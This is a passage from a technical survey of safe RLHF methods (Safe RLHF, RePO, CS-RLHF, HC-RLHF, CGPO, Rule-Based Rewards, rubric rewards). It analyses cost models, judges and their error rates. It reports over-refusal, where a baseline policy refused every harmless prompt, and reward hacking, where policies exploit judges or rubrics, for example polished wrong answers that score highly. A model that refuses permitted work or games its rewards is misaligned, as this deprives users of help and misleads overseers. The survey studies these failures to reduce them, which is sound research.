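| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |

Safe RLHF's row shows compensation in a real model, with low-cost responses offsetting high-cost ones. Its average cost was far below zero, yet 9.4% of its responses had a positive cost. RePO cut that share to 3.9% and earned a higher reward. On Llama-3.2-3B, where Peng's group trained the baselines themselves, 91.5% of RePO's responses were safe, compared with 76.7% of Safe RLHF's.

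The cost model that produced these shares also trained the RePO policy, so it judges that policy leniently. GPT-4 judged 28% of RePO's responses unsafe, though on a mostly different set of prompts, which may account for part of the gap. GPT-4 also ranked Safe RLHF and SACPO in the opposite order. RePO came first under both judges, so its advantage probably isn't just a product of the cost model.

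Peng and colleagues prove that their penalised problem is equivalent to the original one, in which every response has to be safe. That equivalence concerns the ideal solution. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so it can't meet the strict limit, and a capped penalty can only make violations rarer. A response counts as safe if its learned cost is zero or less. If the cost model gives a harmful response a cost in that range, RePO rewards the response for helpfulness with no penalty.

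### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the changing multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[ R(x, y) ] − λ · max( E[ C(x, y) ] − d, 0 )

with a constant λ and with d as the highest average cost allowed. The formula looks like RePO's, but it averages first and takes the positive part afterwards. With the ten costs above and d = 0, the penalty is max(−0.1, 0) = 0, so compensation is still possible. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety on average and not for each response. They argue that a limit on the worst case would make training brittle.

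Their cost model also reduces the problem. It is a classifier, and the cost is its estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that a response is unsafe. A safe response's cost can't go below zero, so it can do little to offset an unsafe one, and the average cost is close to the share of unsafe responses. For example, nine responses at 0.05 and one at 0.95 average 0.14, which exceeds a limit of 0.1.

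The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the penalty. A policy that meets the limit pays nothing. One that exceeds it by more than ε pays more than λε, which it can recover only through a higher reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the extra reward can't exceed R_max, so with λ ≥ R_max/ε the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. (If rewards can also be as low as −R_max, as the theorem's wording allows, λ has to be twice as large.)

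With rewards between 0 and 10 and a permitted excess of 0.01, λ would have to be 1,000. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate λ by trying several values, without using R_max. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the model they trained. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which PPO may not do.

One of their two complaints about Safe RLHF's cost model is that the ranking term forces a gap even between two harmless responses and can push the slightly worse one above zero. They argue that k responses to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the rankings outweigh the labels. But in Dai and colleagues' loss, every comparison includes a label term for each response, so label terms grow as fast as comparisons. Suppose a safe response has a cost of exactly zero and is compared with a safer one at −1. The ranking term pushes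 its cost up with a force of σ(−1), about 0.27, while its own label term pushes it down with a force of 0.5. As long as the labels and rankings are consistent, this loss keeps safe responses below zero.

They give evidence for their other complaint, that the cost model reacts to alarming words. One response told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith, yet the Safe RLHF cost model marked it unsafe. Of 1,000 responses by the Safe RLHF policy, that cost model rated only 94 safe. The new one rated 786 safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those.

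The figure of 94 is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, in which the Safe RLHF cost model passed 90.6% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses. The two groups used different prompts, but the gap is so large that they may also have read the scores on different scales.

Human judges compared the two policies' responses to 1,172 prompts. CS-RLHF won 677 comparisons to 455 on harmlessness and 602 to 503 on helpfulness, and the rest were ties. Its lead over SACPO on harmlessness was much narrower, at 554 to 509. CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons don't show which change helped. The result also seems at odds with Dai and colleagues' finding that a plain classifier makes a poor cost signal. Pandit's group trained their classifier on 2,500 examples chosen to include jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and harmless uses of alarming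 words, and the choice of data may matter more than the loss.

### Testing the limit on held-out prompts

Even a limit on the average can fail because of chance. Training estimates the average from limited samples, and a policy can look compliant on those samples and exceed the limit on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a test after training. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts and trains the policy on the rest. It then generates responses to the m held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

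U = average cost + t · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If U is zero or less, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. To make a pass more likely, training uses a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

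The test accounts for sampling error, but it still lets safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average. Suppose again that 90% of responses cost −1 and 10% cost +8. The average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 2.7. With 1,000 held-out prompts, U is about +0.01 and the policy narrowly fails. With 4,000 prompts, the number Chittepu and colleagues reserved in one experiment, U is about −0.05 and the policy passes. The larger sample makes it more certain that the average is below zero, but one response in ten is still unsafe.

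In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B at 90% confidence, every policy passed the test and stayed within the limit on a large held-out dataset. That fits the guarantee, though if the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. A separate experiment with Llama-3.2-3B tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met it every time, while Safe RLHF missed it at −9 and −12. Each setting had only one trial. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts for harmlessness and preferred HC-RLHF's on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

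The guarantee assumes that the sample average is close to normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail when attackers rephrase their requests.

A bigger difficulty is that the bound, with its 90% confidence, applies only to a learned score. Chittepu and colleagues left the label terms out of the cost model's loss and trained it only on comparisons, so its zero point doesn't mark the border between safe and unsafe. Restoring the label terms would correct the zero point, but the test still could not detect harm that the cost model misses.

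### Why the updates can oscillate

In the three-step example, the multiplier rose past 1.33, the policy became safer, and the multiplier then fell far enough that the training objective favoured the dangerous answer again. Alternating updates tend to oscillate like this because the policy and the multiplier are each updated in response to the other's most recent state.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a simple example. One player chooses x to maximise the product x · y and the other chooses y to minimise it, both using gradient steps with step size a. The solution is x = y = 0. But if both players move at once, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + a²), so they spiral outwards.

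The average of the iterates can still converge in problems of this type, and the standard guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to such averages. These guarantees are of little use to a developer who deploys the last policy and can't easily average every policy from a training run. The KL penalty damps the policy's oscillation, but nothing similar damps the multiplier's. CGPO avoids the problem by not using multipliers.

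Li and colleagues keep the multiplier, but they update the policy and the multiplier each using a prediction of how the other will change next. In their implementation, the multiplier's update uses 2g_t − g_(t−1) in place of g_t, where g_t is the current violation and g_(t−1) is the previous one. If the violation has dropped from 4 to 2, this expression equals 0 and the multiplier doesn't change. In the earlier example, λ would have stayed at 1.49 in the second step instead of rising to 2.01.

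They prove that the last policy and multiplier approach the solution, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor per step. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that the rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. It also treats the policy as a table of probabilities that training can set freely.

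For a neural network, they prove the weaker result that the policy approaches a region around the solution. The size of the region depends on how far each update is from the exact one. The result also requires further conditions on how smoothly the policy depends on its parameters. Assuming a minimum probability is also awkward for long responses, because a particular response of several hundred words can have an extremely small probability. As with the other methods, the solution is for the learned rewards and costs.

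Li and colleagues first tested the new method on a problem with only two possible responses, where the limit allows the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. The method settled on the correct policy, while ordinary updates kept oscillating. They then trained Alpaca-7B with Dai's reward and cost models, and their method ended with a higher reward and a lower cost than ordinary updates. They chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, with a policy learning rate about five times the one Dai and colleagues used. The experiment shows that the prediction makes training more tolerant of large steps, but a carefully tuned Safe RLHF run may not need it. They also kept the standard PPO update for the policy and used the prediction only for the multiplier, so the method they tested is simpler than the one in the proofs.

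### Limits without reinforcement learning

Several methods enforce the same kind of limit with DPO, which takes less compute than PPO and is usually easier to run. Constrained DPO, which Zixuan Liu and two colleagues proposed in 2024, scores responses with R − λC, relabels each pair so that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and runs DPO on the new pairs. It still needs a reward model and a cost model.

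Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, need neither. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, which gives a policy π_help. For a pair of responses, write Δ for the value at the more harmful one minus the value at the less harmful one. The ideal policy for R − λC with a KL penalty satisfies

ΔR − λ · ΔC = τ · Δlog( π / π_ref )

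and π_help already contains the difference in reward, since ΔR = τ · Δlog( π_help / π_ref ). Substituting this removes the reference model and leaves

ΔC = (τ / λ) · Δlog( π_help / π )

The method trains π on the harmlessness comparisons by minimising the average of −log σ(ΔC), the same loss that would otherwise train a cost model. To fit the comparisons, π has to give the more harmful response a lower probability relative to the safer one than π_help does, and a larger λ requires a bigger shift. MODPO uses the same approach with the objectives swapped, training on helpfulness comparisons and taking the safety scores as given. The developer trains two models instead of three, or only one if a suitable helpful model already exists. But the multiplier still has to change between rounds, and the policy has to be retrained each time.

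Du and colleagues also prove bounds on how much reward the policy loses and how far it exceeds the limit. These bounds assume that annotators' comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some underlying cost. With a fixed dataset, the bounds also depend on how well the comparisons cover the responses the policy might give.

Huang and colleagues (2024) instead find the multiplier before training the policy. The ideal policy for any λ has a known formula, so they can search for the right λ without training a policy for each value, and then train once. Li and colleagues point out that the search relies on the ideal policy, which a real network may not be able to match.

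A developer can also apply a cost model after training. Pandit and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt, score them and choose among them, and they report that ten samples were enough in their tests. This leaves the policy unchanged but multiplies the compute needed to generate an answer. It also makes the cost model's errors matter more, because the response with the lowest predicted cost out of ten is more likely than a typical response to be one whose harm the cost model has underestimated.

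## Building the judges

A cost model squeezes every kind of harm into one learned score. CGPO uses a separate pass/fail judge for each requirement. Xu and colleagues built six of them:

| Judge | How it checks a response | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Program compares the final answer | True answer |
| Code | Program runs unit tests | Tests |
| Precise instructions | Program checks the text | List of format rules |
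| False refusal | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | None |
| Factuality | Llama 3 70B, not fine-tuned | True answer |
| Safety | Llama Guard 2, Meta's open safety classifier | Safety guidelines |

### Checking with a program

Each prompt needs reference data that a rule-based judge can compare with the response. For mathematics, this is the correct answer. In one of CGPO's prompts, the policy is asked for the average of the two real solutions of ax² − 2ax + b = 0, and the stored answer is 1. The instructions also require the policy to end with "The final answer is [answer]". The judge extracts the answer from the last sentence and compares it with the stored one. It doesn't check the working, so a response that reaches 1 through faulty reasoning still passes.

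For code, the reference data are unit tests, each giving an input and the required output. The judge extracts the code from the response, runs it and requires it to pass every test. One prompt asks for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common and comes with three tests. A function that returned three memorised results would pass, so the judge needs many tests, including some with unusual inputs.

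For format instructions, the reference data list the rules that apply, such as "capital letters only". The judge then counts paragraphs, searches for forbidden words or checks whether the response is valid JSON, a standard data format. It covers more than 30 types of instruction.

Ordinary user prompts rarely contain such instructions, so Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 30,000 prompts, each combining a topic with up to three instructions. They generated responses to each prompt and kept the 11,668 prompts with both passing and failing responses, since they needed both to build preference pairs.

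### Right answers in the wrong form

CGPO's mathematics judge fails responses that solve the problem but don't state the answer in the requested format. The code judge does the same when it can't find the code. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these are false rejections but keep them on purpose, because they expect the policy to learn to follow format instructions as well as to solve the problem. This is reasonable because the prompt states the format, so the policy has the information it needs to comply.

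Failing an answer over a format that the prompt never mentioned is harder to justify. *TinyV* (2025), a study of false rejections in mathematics, describes a stored answer written as (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, +∞) and a response that omits the plus sign. Failing this response teaches the policy no mathematics, and at best teaches it the notation used in the stored answers.

Such rejections can be very common. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a language model trained as a checker accepted 78.7%. Lists and free text were the hardest to check. The comparison relies on Gemini's judgments and leaves out the answers Gemini rejected, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the trained model would accept.

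Language model judges can be too lenient. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly right, while a strict script failed a correct answer because of the box around it. The paper's method relies mainly on the rule-based verdict and uses a model's graded score to distinguish between responses in harder cases.

Rule-based checkers also differ in accuracy. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares several mathematics checkers on the same model outputs, with some of the results checked by hand. Two of the checkers accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones more often than the rest. A developer can run the same comparison in an afternoon, before any training.

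### Asking a language model

When a requirement is too loose for a program to check, the developer writes a template that puts the response and any reference data into a question with two allowed answers.

CGPO's factuality template gives the judge the question, the true answer and the policy's response. The judge has to reply TRUE or FALSE to whether the response contains the factual information from the true answer. Having the true answer makes this much easier. For a question about who was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, the judge only has to recognise "Harry S. Truman" in the response. But the template doesn't cover false claims made alongside the true answer. If a response names Truman and adds that he took office in 1960, a judge that follows the template literally should pass it.

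The false refusal template contains only the response. The judge can therefore detect a refusal but not whether it was justified, so its verdict is useful only on prompts already known to be harmless. If the prompt asked for bomb-making instructions, the judge would mark a correct refusal as a failure.

Xu and colleagues get the judge's verdict by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two permitted answers, rather than by having it generate a word. If the safety judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.6, with the rest spread over other words, the verdict is "safe" every time. If the judge sampled its answer instead, it would call the response unsafe about 30% of the time, so the same response could pass once and fail the next time.

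The probabilities also provide a score:

s = P(unsafe) / ( P(unsafe) + P(safe) )

Here, s is about 0.33. Picking the more probable word means failing every response with s above 0.5, but the developer can set a stricter threshold.

Asking the judge to write down a score works less well. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) asked Llama 3 70B to score responses between 0 and 1, but the model nearly always gave 0, 0.5 or 1, so the paper used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead. Some rules had nothing to do with the prompt, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime. Both probabilities can then be tiny, and dividing by their sum, as in the formula above, can still give a score near 0 or 1. The paper therefore used the difference P(Yes) − P(No), which stays near zero when both are small.

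A judge that must give its verdict immediately can't reason first. For difficult requirements, a developer can let the judge write an analysis and then read the verdict probabilities, though this requires generating more text for each verdict.

The compute used per verdict matters because training needs so many verdicts. With a batch size of 1,024 and 600 updates, a CGPO run involves at least 600,000 responses, and several judges may check each one. A small fine-tuned model takes little compute to run and can learn a narrow task such as spotting refusals, but it needs labelled examples and further training whenever the requirement changes, while a large general model needs only a new prompt.

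Small models judge poorly with a prompt alone. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI models of four sizes on the same yes-or-no questions about responses. The largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, averaged 93.6% accuracy. A model trained with about 0.5% as much compute averaged 74.8%, and the smallest averaged 43.8%.

### Pass/fail or graded

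When a response has to pass several pass/fail judges, their false rejections add up. If five judges each wrongly fail 4% of good responses, and their errors are independent, together they reject about 18% of them. Pass/fail verdicts also don't show which response came closest to passing when all eight responses to a hard prompt fail.

Graded judges keep this information and suit requirements that a response can partly meet, such as covering the important points in a medical answer. But adding the grades together creates another weighted sum, so good marks on some criteria can offset a serious failure on another.

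### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues break safe behaviour into 21 propositions, which are simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A written policy specifies which propositions should be true for each kind of prompt. A request for malware calls for a brief apology and a refusal without a lecture. A message from someone considering self-harm calls for sympathy and encouragement to seek help, but no instructions. A harmless request calls for an answer. Mu and colleagues found that language models judge such narrow propositions more accurately than they apply a long policy as a whole.

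A language model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true, again from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Multiplying the relevant probabilities also gives an estimate for each of five overall classes, from ideal to disallowed. Training then maximises

r_total(x, y) = r_help(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

where r_help is an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons.

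To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the harmful content. The propositions determine how the four should rank. For every pair in which response a should beat response b, the loss is

max( 0, 1 + r_total(x, b) − r_total(x, a) )

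which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 3 and a refusal a score of 1, and the judge puts the probability of disallowed content at 0.95 for the instructions and 0.02 for the refusal. With a weight of −2 on that proposition, the totals are 1.10 and 0.96, so the instructions still score higher and the loss is 1.14. With a weight of −4, the totals are −0.80 and 0.92, and the loss is zero.

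Each kind of prompt has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. The weights are specific to one reward model, so a developer has to refit them when that model changes. The combined score is still a weighted sum, so a harmful response can outscore a harmless one if its helpfulness score is high enough.

Mu and colleagues compared this method with a baseline trained on safety ratings from experienced annotators. The first version of the baseline refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. Too few of the annotators' examples for harmless prompts showed a refusal as the worse response, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as answers. The researchers had to insert refusals into the data by hand. With propositions, the policy loses reward whenever it refuses needlessly.

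The table compares the corrected baseline with Rule-Based Rewards and with a model trained only for helpfulness. For the first two columns, members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them. The last column covers unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

| Training | Disallowed content | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe on WildChat (Llama Guard 2) |
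|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| Human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

None of the three models beats another on both safety and usefulness. Mu and colleagues combine the two in an F1 score, which favours models that do well on both. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards scores highest, at 97.1, and the one trained on human data scores 91.7. But the model trained with no safety data scores 95.8, so F1 is a poor guide for a developer who considers one unsafe response worse than several needless refusals. That developer might choose the human data.

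The propositions also helped a model that was already too cautious. When Mu and colleagues added them to the reward model trained on human safety data, the share of harmless prompts that a smaller policy refused fell by 16 percentage points.

The choice of judge affects the measured level of safety. OpenAI's own propositions flagged disallowed content in 30.7% of the helpfulness-only model's WildChat responses, more than twice Llama Guard's figure. Both judges ranked the three models in the same order.

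### Rubrics and checklists

Mu's propositions are the same for every prompt of a given kind. In 2025, several groups began to train on criteria written for each prompt. This extends the approach to fields where a program can't check the answer and general criteria don't capture what makes an answer good.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge then marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is

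r(x, y) = ( w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ) / ( w₁ + w₂ + … )

where c is 1 for an item that the response meets and 0 for one it doesn't. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common mistakes to avoid 0.9.

One of their examples shows how partial credit can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven items worth 5.3 points in total. A response that calculates 780 correctly, uses the patient's data and then recommends the full dose fails the items on safe dosing, partial correction and overcorrection. It could still earn 2.7 points, or 51% of the reward, whereas a pass/fail judge for the dose would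 give it zero.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which generally worked better than adding up the items. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on various rewards and scored it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
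| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped almost as much as a rubric alone, so a developer who has good reference answers should try them first. Importance labels made no clear difference in a separate test, where rubrics scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

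The main result is a relative improvement of up to 31% over a plain rating on HealthBench. This is weaker evidence than it seems because GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the evaluation. The improvement was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where the score depends very little on a judge.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to everyday instructions. To write a checklist, a model reads several responses of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. For each item, Qwen2.5-72B scores a response from 0 to 100, and the judge averages 25 of these scores. If a program can check the item exactly, the average also includes the program's result of 0 or 100. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of responses whose scores clearly differ.

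Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a checklist scored by both programs and a language model judge raised the share of FollowBench prompts on which it met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%. The same judge without a checklist lowered the share to 70.3%. With a checklist, programs alone gave 73.6% and the language model alone gave 73.8%. But when training started from the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, leaving out the programs gave better results.

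Averaging a program's score with a language model's is questionable when the program can settle the matter. If an instruction forbids commas and the program finds one, it gives the response a 0, but a score of 90 from the language model raises the average to 45 even though the response violates the instruction.

The checklists also failed to stop early policies from sometimes writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. In a test of choosing the safer of two responses, checklist scores were right 71.4% of the time, while two specialised reward models were right 93.0% and 90.5% of the time. Grading was also slow, taking 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours but made the policy less reliable on harder constraints.

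Work from 2026 focuses on what rubrics leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a judge that wrongly marks an item as met from a rubric that lacks the item. A stronger judge makes fewer marking errors but can't solve the problem of missing items. In one experiment, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model.

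*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit by scoring responses on a random selection of its items. In each round, it uses the same selection for all responses to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

Rubrics can also supplement a program that checks only the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics even when the answer is right. It also cites work in which combining checkable answers with rubrics outperformed using either alone.

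### Testing a judge before training

A developer can measure a judge's errors before any training. The developer first samples responses from the policy to be trained, using the prompts it will train on. Mu and colleagues tested their judge on synthetic responses written to show particular traits, which covers rare faults well. But a real policy's mistakes may be subtler, so a test set should contain both sampled and synthetic responses. Two people should then independently label each response for the one requirement that the judge checks, without seeing its verdict. A second label helps catch careless labels, which can make a correct verdict look like an error.

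The next step is to calculate the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, because a useless judge can still have high overall accuracy. In Mu and colleagues' test of whether a response contains disallowed content, the smallest model was right 7.4% of the time and the next smallest 92.5%. These figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if the first model nearly always answered yes and the second nearly always no. If so, only about 38 of the 518 responses contained disallowed content, and a judge that always answered no would be right about 92.5% of the time.

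The largest model was right 96.9% of the time, which leaves about 16 errors. Accuracy alone doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms, so the model could have missed anywhere from none to about 40% of the disallowed content.

The developer should also calculate both rates for each category of prompt, because a judge that works well on violence may do badly on medical advice. Rare categories need extra samples, because a judge that catches all 100 violations in a sample could still have an actual false acceptance rate of about 3%.

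The last step is to choose the threshold according to the cost of each error. In this invented example, people have labelled 100 responses unsafe and 900 safe, and the judge fails any response whose score s exceeds the threshold:

| Threshold | Unsafe passed | Safe failed | Cost if errors are equal | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 18 | **38** | 218 | 1,018 |
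| 0.20 | 8 | 54 | 62 | **134** | 454 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 180 | 183 | 210 | **330** |

The last three columns count a false rejection as 1 and a false acceptance as 1, 10 or 50. The best threshold falls as false acceptances become more costly. If s were an accurate probability, the developer could calculate the threshold directly as

cost of a false rejection / ( cost of a false rejection + cost of a false acceptance )

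which gives about 0.09 at 10 to 1. A judge's probabilities are often overconfident, so it is safer to choose from the labelled sample. The ratio depends on the requirement. Passing instructions for a weapon is much worse than failing a harmless answer, while for a limit on the number of paragraphs the two errors matter about equally. It also depends on how each error affects the policy during training, where *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites evidence that false acceptances often do more damage.

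A developer who tunes a judge's prompt or threshold on one set of labels should measure its error rates on another. Mu and colleagues tuned their prompts on the same 518 responses they used to measure accuracy, so their accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Xu and colleagues describe CGPO's judges in detail but give no error rates for them.

If a prompt's category determines which judges or rules apply, the developer also needs to test whether prompts are categorized correctly. Mu and colleagues categorized prompts automatically, and people agreed with only 85% of the labels that marked a prompt as harmless enough to answer. The other 15% could be judged by the wrong rule, even if the judge applies that rule perfectly.

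## Updating the model from the judges' verdicts

CGPO uses the judges' verdicts to update the policy without a Lagrange multiplier. For each prompt, the current policy generates several responses, and every judge assigned to that kind of prompt checks each one. Responses that satisfy all the judges go into one group and the rest go into another. The optimiser then makes responses in the first group more probable, and the updated policy generates the next round of responses.

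Xu and colleagues' pseudocode for the procedure joins the judges' verdicts with "or", which would let a response pass by satisfying any one judge. In the text, they require a response to satisfy every constraint, so the "or" is evidently a mistake for "and".

### The constrained problem

For a single task, the problem is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to P( y passes every judge ) ≥ 1 and KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≤ KL_max

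The first condition requires the probability of passing to be at least 1, so it forbids any failing response. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) restates the problem with "> 0" in place of "≥ 1", but a policy that passed once in a million responses would meet this looser condition. The second condition caps the policy's drift from the reference model, whereas ordinary RLHF only subtracts a penalty for drift.

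No language model can meet the first condition exactly, just as none can meet RePO's strict limit, so CGPO trains the model by rewarding only responses that pass the judges' checks.

### The calibrated reward and the gate

Raw reward-model scores are hard to compare across prompts. A score of 2 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, because the reward model learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore measure each response against a fixed baseline response ȳ:

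R(x, y) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ) )

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this calibrated reward is the estimated probability that a person would prefer y to the baseline. It lies between 0 and 1, so a single extreme score can't dominate an update. The baseline can be a good response from the existing training data, or one the reference model generates before training starts.

The gate then sets the reward of every failing response to zero:

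R_gated(x, y) = R(x, y), if y passes every judge

R_gated(x, y) = 0, otherwise

Because the calibrated reward is always above zero, a failing response can never get a higher reward than a passing one, whereas it can with Llama 2's gate.

The size of the advantage depends on the baseline. A passing response that scores three points below the baseline receives only 0.047, so training hardly distinguishes it from a violation. A developer who uses excellent human-written answers as baselines therefore weakens the gate until the policy's responses score nearly as well. With a very weak baseline, responses that beat it by five and six points receive 0.993 and 0.998, so training barely favors the better one.

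Xu and colleagues also multiply the gated reward by a factor that depends on drift:

max( 1 − log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) / KL_max, 0 )

If KL_max is 20 and the policy is 148 times as likely as the reference model to give a response, the logarithm of that ratio is about 5, so the response's reward is multiplied by 0.75. At a logarithm of 20, the reward would be zero. If the policy is less likely than the reference model to give the response, the logarithm is negative and the factor is above 1, so the final reward can exceed 1.

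This factor removes the reward for drifting further on a given response, but an update for one prompt also changes the policy's behaviour on others. The factor alone therefore can't guarantee that the policy stays within the KL limit, although they write that it strictly bounds the divergence.

### One batch through three optimisers

Xu and colleagues propose three ways to update the policy. Calibrated Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG) uses every response, Constrained Online DPO (CODPO) uses one passing and one failing response, and Calibrated Regularized Reward Ranking Fine-tuning (CRRAFT) uses only the best passing response.

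The scores in this example are invented. The batch contains only one prompt, a mathematics problem. The baseline response scores 1.0, and the policy gives four responses. The policy has not yet drifted from the reference model, so the KL factor is 1.

| Response | Score | Verdict | Calibrated | Gated | CRPG | CODPO | CRRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but wrong | 3.0 | Fail | 0.881 | 0 | −0.308 | – | – |
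| Clear and right | 2.0 | Pass | 0.731 | 0.731 | +0.423 | Preferred | Weight 0.731 |
| Terse but right | 1.0 | Pass | 0.500 | 0.500 | +0.192 | – | – |
| Muddled and wrong | −1.0 | Fail | 0.119 | 0 | −0.308 | Rejected | – |

CRPG changes the policy's parameters θ according to

θ_new = θ + α · average of [ ( R̃(x, y) − mean ) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

where α is the learning rate, R̃ is the gated reward after the KL factor, and the mean is taken over the whole batch. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes response y more probable. Here the mean is 0.308, so CRPG pushes both right answers up and both wrong ones down.

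If the mean were not subtracted, the wrong answers would have a weight of zero and would lose probability only as the right ones gained it. Subtracting the mean makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. The judge makes a much bigger difference. If training used the calibrated rewards without the gate, the mean would be 0.558, and the polished wrong answer would get the largest positive weight of the four, +0.323, while the terse right answer would get −0.058.

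CODPO takes the highest-scoring passing response and the lowest-scoring failing one and trains on them as a DPO pair. Writing Δ for the value at the passing response y⁺ minus the value at the failing one, training increases

log σ( τ · Δlog( π / π_ref ) ) + ( c / |y⁺| ) · log π(y⁺|x)

where c is a constant and |y⁺| is the length of the passing response. The second term is needed because DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both of them less probable. The update that Xu and colleagues print subtracts the gradient of this quantity, which would train the policy towards the failing response. The sign should be a plus.

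In the example, CODPO uses the clear right answer as the preferred response and the muddled wrong one as the rejected response. The polished wrong answer is the most likely reward hack in the group, because the reward model scores it highest, but CODPO leaves it out of the pair and so doesn't push it down directly. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this point, which is inferred from their selection rule. The polished answer may still become less likely as the clear right one becomes more likely, or because it shares mistakes with the muddled one. A developer could target the likely hack by rejecting the highest-scoring failing answer instead, but Xu and colleagues report no test of that variant.

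CODPO also ignores the size of the scores once it has chosen the pair. A passing response that barely outscores its failing partner gets the same initial push as one that outscores it by four points.

CRRAFT builds on reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which samples several responses, picks the one with the highest reward and runs a step of supervised fine-tuning on it. CRRAFT first discards the failing responses and any whose drift exceeds KL_max, then trains on the best remaining response, weighted by its calibrated reward. It therefore trains on the clear right answer, with a weight of 0.731, whereas RAFT without judges would have trained on the polished wrong one.

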